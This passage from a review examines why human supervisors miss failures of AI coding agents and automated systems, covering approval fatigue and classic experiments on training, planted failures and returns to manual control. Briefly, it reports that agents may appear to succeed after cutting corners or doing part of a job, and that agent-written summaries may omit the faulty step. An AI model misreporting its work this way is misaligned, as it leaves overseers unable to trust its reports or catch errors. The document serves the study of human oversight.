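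People may also stop checking code once it passes its tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses research on developers who oversee coding agents, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Even experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. These shortcuts save time and often give the right answer, but they fail for the kind of defect that Dissanayake and colleagues used. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) adds that tests may not suit the person relying on them. Someone who can't program may see that ten tests have passed without knowing which cases the tests leave out.

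Supervisors also often lack the time to check everything an agent does. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than a person can read them, and that some of this material changes or disappears as the agent works. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, but at 10.8 minutes each, a programmer could deal with only about 44 such functions in an eight-hour day. If a team of agents wrote 200 a day and the programmer picked which to check at random, the detection rate could not exceed 22%, even if the programmer noticed every defect in the functions they checked.

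Even a modest increase in output can leave less time to check each task. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. If total review time stayed the same, each task would get about 21% less of it. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of errors because they had less time, even if they were as attentive as before.

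Reading a summary can save a supervisor time and help them find the important parts of a long job. Narayanan and Feigh's *Designing for oversight* (2026) examines how dependence on AI and the abstraction of information affect people who supervise decision-making teams. If an agent writes the summary and leaves out the step that went wrong, reading it carefully doesn't make the supervisor any more likely to notice the mistake.

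Agents also act while people are supervising them, so supervising them has some of the same problems as watching a process. Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. If harmful requests are rare, this is consistent with how people treat other rare faults. But their position paper draws on earlier research and people's own accounts, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests people approve.

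Late detection can also do harm. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow because agents work quickly and across several systems. They also note that an agent may appear to have succeeded when it has done only part of the job or cut corners. A supervisor who looks only at the finished result may miss a failure that was visible earlier. Recording only whether the person found the mistake, and not when, would hide much of the harm.

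### When the manual comparison loses its meaning

The monitoring gap is a useful measure only if the manual detection rate is a sensible standard.

The manual rate can fall when people get used to AI. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged whether news items were fake. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help. But by the fourth week, their accuracy without help was 15 percentage points lower than before the study, and about a quarter of them felt they were getting better. Suppose a group had a manual detection rate of 75% and caught 55% of a machine's failures. If its manual rate also fell by 15 points, to 60%, and nothing else changed, the gap would shrink from 20 points to five, although nobody had become better at monitoring.

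Manual work and supervision are also hard to compare because they can take different amounts of time. A programmer may find many mistakes while spending two days writing a program by hand, but spend only 20 minutes checking an agent's version. If they catch fewer mistakes in the agent's version, the reason could be inattention, the shorter time or less familiarity with the code. A researcher could give them two days to check it, but then the agent would save them no time. Even with unequal times, the comparison can show how using the agent changes the quality of the finished program, but it can't show why by itself.

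The formula for the gap gives absurd results for a task that the supervisor could not do at all. If the manual detection rate is set at zero because people complete none of the task by hand, a supervisor who catches 10% of the agent's mistakes has a gap of minus 10 points. Monitoring then appears better than manual control, even though 90% of the mistakes get through.

This can happen in ordinary work. Less experienced programmers in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task than in their own. Scientists often write programs to simulate things they can't observe directly, so they may not know what a correct result looks like. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues didn't understand all of the code but accepted it after running tests, because they understood the expected output. Such people can still notice an obviously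 impossible result. But we can't learn much about whether their checking is good enough by comparing it with how they would have written the program themselves.

Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm from the AI less likely or less severe. Researchers can test this without having people do the task by hand, by comparing an agent working alone with the same agent under supervision. Whether oversight is effective also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

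A supervisor can make the result worse by this standard. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 pieces of work and gets 20 wrong. A supervisor who corrects 39% of the mistakes leaves about 12. But if the supervisor also wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct pieces, that adds about 10 mistakes, for a total of about 22, slightly more than without supervision. False alarms matter more as agents make fewer mistakes, because there is more correct work to spoil and less wrong work to fix.

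Doing better than an unsupervised agent is also an easy standard to meet. A supervisor who corrects one mistake in a hundred and introduces no new ones has reduced the harm, but few people would want to rely on that supervisor in a hospital. Researchers can learn more by planting known mistakes in an agent's work, measuring how many of them people find in a fixed time, and comparing that with what an expert finds when given much longer.

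Researchers can only plant mistakes that they understand. This is easy when the mistake is a billing function that ignores refunds. It is much harder when an agent does work that no available expert could do or fully check, because nobody can be sure what the agent's real mistakes look like. Supervisors could find most of the planted mistakes and still miss the real ones. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations. In those situations, a high detection rate would not show that the work is safe.

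## What reduces the gap: experience, training and returns to manual control

Most remedies for the monitoring gap try to change how people watch the machine rather than the machine itself. Employers can choose experienced people, trainers can let them see the machine fail, and designers can have the task return to manual control from time to time. Returns to manual control have produced the largest improvements, but only in small experiments from the early 1990s. A larger experiment in 2013 did not reproduce them.

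Many of these studies have no manual condition, so they can't show how much of the gap remains.

### Experienced pilots

Pilots learn to scan their instruments in a regular pattern, and they might keep the habit when a machine takes over the checking. The comparison in Morrison's collection is consistent with this. The gap was 15 percentage points for the eight pilots and 43 for the 12 non-pilots. The pilots were no better at checking the gauges by hand, so most of the difference came from catching more of the machine's failures.

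The pilots may have monitored better for reasons other than flying experience. People who become pilots may be more careful to begin with, or may take a cockpit simulation more seriously than other volunteers. With only eight pilots, one or two who monitored unusually well could also account for several points of the difference. A 1998 paper by Indramani Singh and colleagues reports the same comparison again, so it is not independent evidence.

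The gap also appears when pilots use more realistic equipment than wandering pointers. In 2001 Scott Galster and Raja Parasuraman tested pilots qualified to fly on instruments, using an alerting system from real cockpits that shows engine readings and warns the crew of faults. The pilots caught fewer engine faults with the system than when they checked for faults themselves.

Getting used to a particular machine can reduce the benefit of experience in the job. In Bailey's study, people became worse at monitoring highly reliable automation over three sessions as they got used to it. A captain with 10,000 flying hours has had a lot of practice reading instruments, but has also seen the autopilot work properly for most of that time.

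### Practice and attention training

Singh and colleagues reported that 60 minutes of training with the automation was no better than 30 in their experiment with 120 non-pilots. In 2001, Singh, Parasuraman and another colleague also reported an experiment in which up to 60 minutes of practice did not help. Both results count against the explanation that people miss failures because the job is new to them.

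This would be expected if people neglect the gauges because they have learned that they can. If a machine catches 14 of every 16 shifts, and there are 16 shifts every ten minutes, a person sees it succeed 84 times in an hour and fail at most 12 times, so people who practice this way learn to look elsewhere.

People can also be trained to divide their attention deliberately. In variable-priority training, they practise several tasks together while the trainer changes which one matters most. Ulla Metzger and colleagues tried this in 2000, measuring both detection and eye movements. The results favoured the training, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

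### Letting people see the machine fail

Telling people that a machine can fail seems to help much less than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in 24 engineering students, using a version of the simulated life-support system from Manzey's other experiments. The students first practised finding and managing faults by hand. On another day, they trained with a computer aid that raised an alarm and named the fault.

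The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also stayed silent during two of the ten training faults. All the students recorded the faults they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done. The students whose aid had stayed silent therefore found out if they had missed those faults, whereas people doing the gauge task often don't find out what they missed.

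In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% did not report the fault before the cabin reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. This second group had also checked more often, opening about 19 readings a minute when no alarm was on, compared with about 14 in the first group.

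The difference had almost disappeared by the aid's second miss, three faults later, which about a fifth of each group overlooked. By then, the students who had only heard the warning had experienced one real failure, and this was apparently enough to close most of the gap. Experiencing failures in training may therefore help mainly with the first failure on the job, but that help is still valuable if the first failure could kill someone.

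When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students met wrong diagnoses in training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn which function of a machine to distrust, so trainers would have to show them every important kind of failure, including kinds nobody has foreseen, which is impossible.

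The percentages come from only about ten students in each group, and nobody faced equally rare faults without the aid. But the result agrees with other work on the same system. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed and whether they had already seen it fail, and found that earlier failures had stronger effects than length of use. In the 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an early failure was still making people check more after about two hours. That doesn't show whether the effect would last through six months of faultless operation.

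### Planted errors and required checks

An employer could keep showing people failures after training by planting some in their normal work. This would change the earlier calculation of when a look is worthwhile. With two real failures every ten minutes, a person who gives up 0.067 of the value of a catch with each look should ignore the gauges, because the limit is 0.033. Adding three planted failures would raise the limit to 0.083, and the same person should then look every ten seconds.

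The calculation assumes that people can't tell planted failures from real ones and have as much reason to catch the planted ones. Bainbridge's objection that operators who see too many failures will stop trusting the machine also applies. A supervisor could reduce that problem by revealing each planted failure soon afterwards, which would also tell operators what they had missed.

Recent studies have used planted errors to measure how well people check AI, but have not tested whether planting errors improves the checking. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates videos of teaching. Experts said how much they agreed with each rating, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors of four points, but only 29% of those of two points.

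These experts had to give a verdict on every item and still missed more than half of the planted errors. Requiring a verdict doesn't ensure that people compare the rating with the video carefully enough to find a mistake. The requirement may have helped somewhat, but there was no group without it for comparison.

Feedback may matter more than the obligation to check. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who reviewed an agent's code improved after they saw their first results, though practice may also have helped.

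### Differences between people

If some people are much more likely than others to neglect a machine, employers could try to identify them in advance. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire for this purpose, the complacency-potential scale. According to Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, they found that people's scores were modestly related to how poorly they monitored.

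Merritt and colleagues criticise the scale for measuring mainly whether people trust machines, when complacency is about whether people check them. Some of its statements mention video recorders and library card catalogues. Its designers divided the statements into four groups by analysing answers from only 139 people. Later researchers have often ignored the groups and used a single total score.

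The replacement questionnaire has ten statements, some about using automation to reduce workload and the others about monitoring it. Answers about monitoring had a correlation of 0.42 with how often people said they would check a machine, so they account for only about 18% of the variation in those reports. Nobody in the study had to catch a real failure, so its results give employers no basis for choosing operators.

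Choosing confident people to monitor automation could reduce complacency but increase other problems. Prinzel studied self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a particular task well, in people who monitored a simulated cockpit. People with greater self-efficacy were less complacent, but they also made narrower use of automation to manage their workload and had more of the other states that worry aviation researchers, such as daydreaming or becoming absorbed in one task.

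Even a perfect questionnaire would poorly predict scores in a short experiment, because a few failures give only a rough measure of how well a person catches them. Someone who catches half of all failures in the long run has about a 29% chance of catching at most two, or at least six, of the next eight.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Designers can also return the task to manual control for a while. Researchers call this adaptive task allocation. The task passes between person and machine during work, either by a rule or according to performance. The best-known experiment, in Morrison's collection, used the gauge task.

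Eighteen non-pilots tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand while a machine checked the gauges. They worked for three 30-minute sessions, divided into nine ten-minute blocks in all. For one group, the machine checked the gauges throughout. In a second group, everyone checked the gauges by hand for the fifth block, and then the machine took over again. In a third, only people who had caught too few of the machine's failures in the first four blocks did so.

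In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the failures. After the manual block, the two groups that could receive it caught about 62% on average. The gap between their detection rate and the manual rate of about 75% had shrunk from 40 points to about 13. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) reported the same pattern in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (*Human Factors*), with significantly more detections in both groups after the manual block.

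Another chapter in Morrison's collection reports that detection was 60% in the first ten minutes after the manual block, compared with roughly 30% in the group without one, and that the difference then shrank. The 62% is therefore probably close to the level people reached soon after the manual block, not one they maintained for the remaining 40 minutes.

The scheduled and performance-triggered blocks of manual control worked about equally well, but the experiment could hardly have shown a difference between them. According to one account of the design, people in the triggered group skipped the manual block only if they caught at least 57% of the failures. With two failures every ten minutes, someone who catches 35% on average would have about a one in ten chance of reaching 57% by luck. Most people in the triggered group must therefore have been given the manual block, as everyone in the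 scheduled group was.

If researchers pick people because they have just done badly, some of them will do better next time simply because their luck changes. This can't explain the scheduled group's improvement, since nobody in it was given the manual block for scoring badly.

Experienced pilots also benefited from a scheduled block of manual control. Those who had one monitored no better than pilots without one beforehand, but significantly better afterwards. Pilots caught more failures than non-pilots overall, so the manual block added to whatever advantage they already had.

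### How long the benefit lasts

A block of manual control seems to restore detection without slowing its later decline. According to Morrison and his colleagues, detection returned to about its level at the start of the experiment and then declined again at essentially the same rate.

The researchers next tried two manual blocks, one in the fifth ten-minute period and one in the eighth. Detection improved after each, and people monitored significantly better from the first manual block onwards than they had before it. They thought that repeated manual blocks might indefinitely prevent monitoring from deteriorating, but two blocks in a session of about two hours are weak evidence. People might eventually treat a manual block as a routine interruption and ignore the gauges again as soon as it ended.

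In a later study, *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013), returning to manual control had no significant effect on how many failures people caught. Sixty people in four groups took back manual control of the gauges halfway through, and a fifth group never did. The study also compared the original MATB with NASA's newer version, on both cathode-ray and flat screens, and the version of the software did have a significant effect.

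Chance is an unlikely explanation for this failure. The original experiment had about six people in each group and found a difference of about 30 points. The larger groups in 2013 should have made a difference of that size easier to detect, provided people varied about as much. But Stader and colleagues also found that small changes in the display affected monitoring, so the benefit may depend on details of the task that nobody has identified. The early results came mostly from one laboratory, and answering the question will require a large, straightforward repetition of the original design.

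Eye-movement data give some support for manual sessions. In *Automation Type and Reliability Impact on Visual Automation Monitoring and Human Performance*, Avril, Cegarra and colleagues (2022) had people do three MATB tasks for 90 minutes, one of them automated. Only some people had planned manual sessions. The study used four levels of automation reliability, including 0% and 100%.

Without manual sessions, people looked less and less at a perfectly reliable machine, and more and more at one that never worked. Both changes were much smaller among people who had manual sessions. Regular returns to manual control can therefore slow the decline in attention to a reliable machine. This result doesn't show that people catch more failures, because the perfectly reliable machine never failed. People with manual sessions also spent less of the 90 minutes with the automation, so they had less time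 to learn that they could ignore it.

### Why a manual block might help

Checking by hand may refresh a person's internal model of how the gauges normally behave. Kessel and Wickens found that people who had steered a system were better at monitoring it later. In the gauge task, though, people see the same dials whether they check them by hand or monitor the automation, so they could have learned the same thing by watching. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment had practised finding faults by hand, yet most of those who had never seen the aid fail overlooked its first miss. They had practised on a different day, so the effect may have faded.

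A manual block also makes people expect more faults. When a machine catches 14 of every 16 shifts, a person who detects 35% of its failures finds only about three in 40 minutes. In ten minutes of manual control, the same person finds about 12. Faults then seem common, so looking seems more worthwhile and a doubtful pointer seems more likely to indicate a fault. This expectation is partly mistaken, because the machine would have caught most of those 12. If the expectation is the main reason for the improvement, false alarms should rise along with detections.

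Alternatively, the manual block may restore the habit of checking the gauges. For ten minutes, people's glances at the gauges regularly lead to a key press, which a yellow bar confirms. They would then keep glancing for a while after the machine takes over, and stop as the glances no longer lead to anything. This would explain why the benefit fades.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a connectionist model, which is a computer simulation made of many linked units, in which experience strengthens or weakens the links. The model reproduced the decline in monitoring, the better monitoring of machines with variable reliability, and the recovery after a return to manual control. This makes a fairly simple learning process a plausible cause of all three, but a model with different assumptions might reproduce them too.

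People may also benefit from the change itself. Someone who has watched the same display for 40 minutes might recover as well after ten minutes of a different job, or after a cup of coffee, as after a return to manual control.

The experiments in 1993 and 1996 compared a manual block only with uninterrupted automation, so they can't separate these explanations. In another experiment, people monitored very well when a machine's reliability alternated every ten minutes, which regularly gave them many faults to find but never had them do the task by hand. This suggests that finding faults matters more than being in charge. Avril and colleagues found that manual sessions also reduced the increase in how much people looked at a machine that always failed, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the sessions work only by making people expect more failures.

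A direct test would have four groups do different things for ten minutes in the middle of an automated session. The first group would check the gauges by hand. The second would keep using the machine, but it would miss all 16 shifts. The third would watch examples of normal and faulty pointers without reporting anything, and the fourth would rest. If the second group improved as much as the first, designers could get the benefit by giving people faults to find, without taking the machine away.

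### When to hand the task back

Whether a period of manual control helps may depend on when it happens. In a follow-up to their early experiments, researchers tested this with 24 pilots in a one-hour simulated flight. Tracking was difficult in the first and last 20 minutes, as flying is during take-off and landing, and easy in between. One group checked the engine display by hand for ten minutes during the easy part and had help with tracking during the difficult parts. A second group had the opposite arrangement, so they did the extra checking when they were busiest. A third group had neither the manual checking nor the help with tracking.

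The pilots who took over the engine display in the quiet period caught significantly more automation failures than the other two groups, and their advantage continued into the last 20 minutes. The pilots who took it over when they were busy did no better than those who never took it over. However, the successful group also had an easier tracking task in the last 20 minutes, which would have left them more attention for the engine display. The experiment shows that the whole arrangement worked, but not how much the period of manual control contributed.

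Switching very often may worsen performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people could hand the tracking task to a fully reliable machine for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes. In other sessions, a computer made the switches in a pattern another person had chosen. Performance was slightly worse with switching, especially when the computer made the switches. It also fell as the number of switches rose.

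The researchers called the analysis preliminary. People who were already struggling might have switched more often, so poor performance may have caused some of the switching. The experiment also measured how well people did their own tasks, not how many of a machine's failures they caught. By contrast, the researchers found no loss of performance when tasks changed hands only every ten minutes. Switching may become too frequent at some interval between two and ten minutes, at least for tasks like these.

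Letting people refuse a manual block made no clear difference in early results. In a further experiment, one group could override the computer when it returned the gauges to them, and two groups could not. All three seemed to benefit for several blocks. But people may be poor judges of when they need a change. In another study in the collection, people could choose when to automate the tracking task during a 100-minute session. By the second period they were tired, and those managing their fuel worst seldom used the automation. People that tired might be just as slow to ask for a task back.

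### What a manual block costs

While a person works alone, some faults that the machine would have caught go undetected. For example, if 16 faults occur every ten minutes and the machine catches 87.5% of them, it misses two. A person who catches 35% of the machine's misses leaves about 1.3 faults undetected. If the same person catches 75% of faults by hand, they miss four in a ten-minute manual block, about 2.7 more than with the machine.

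If the person then catches 62% of the failures, they find about 0.54 more in each ten-minute block. More generally, let r be the machine's reliability, m the manual detection rate, and d and d′ the detection rates for automation failures before and after the manual block. The number of later blocks that the full benefit must last to repay the cost is

B = (r + (1 − r)d − m) / ((1 − r)(d′ − d)).

With these figures, B is five blocks, or 50 minutes, but the original experiment had only 40 minutes left after the manual block, and the benefit was fading. So on a simple count of faults, such a manual block would have done more harm than good. With a machine that is 99% reliable, the benefit would have to last 15 hours.

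The case for manual blocks is stronger if the machine's failures are more dangerous than ordinary faults. If each failure does twice as much harm as an ordinary fault, the 50 minutes falls to about 18. A block can also be worthwhile because it keeps up a pilot's manual skills, a benefit the calculation doesn't include.

Designers could keep most faults from going undetected during the manual block by letting the machine continue checking silently and raise the alarm only if the person has not reported a fault in time. The person would still have to look for every fault. But people who knew about the backup might rely on it and neglect the gauges during the ten minutes meant to make them look.
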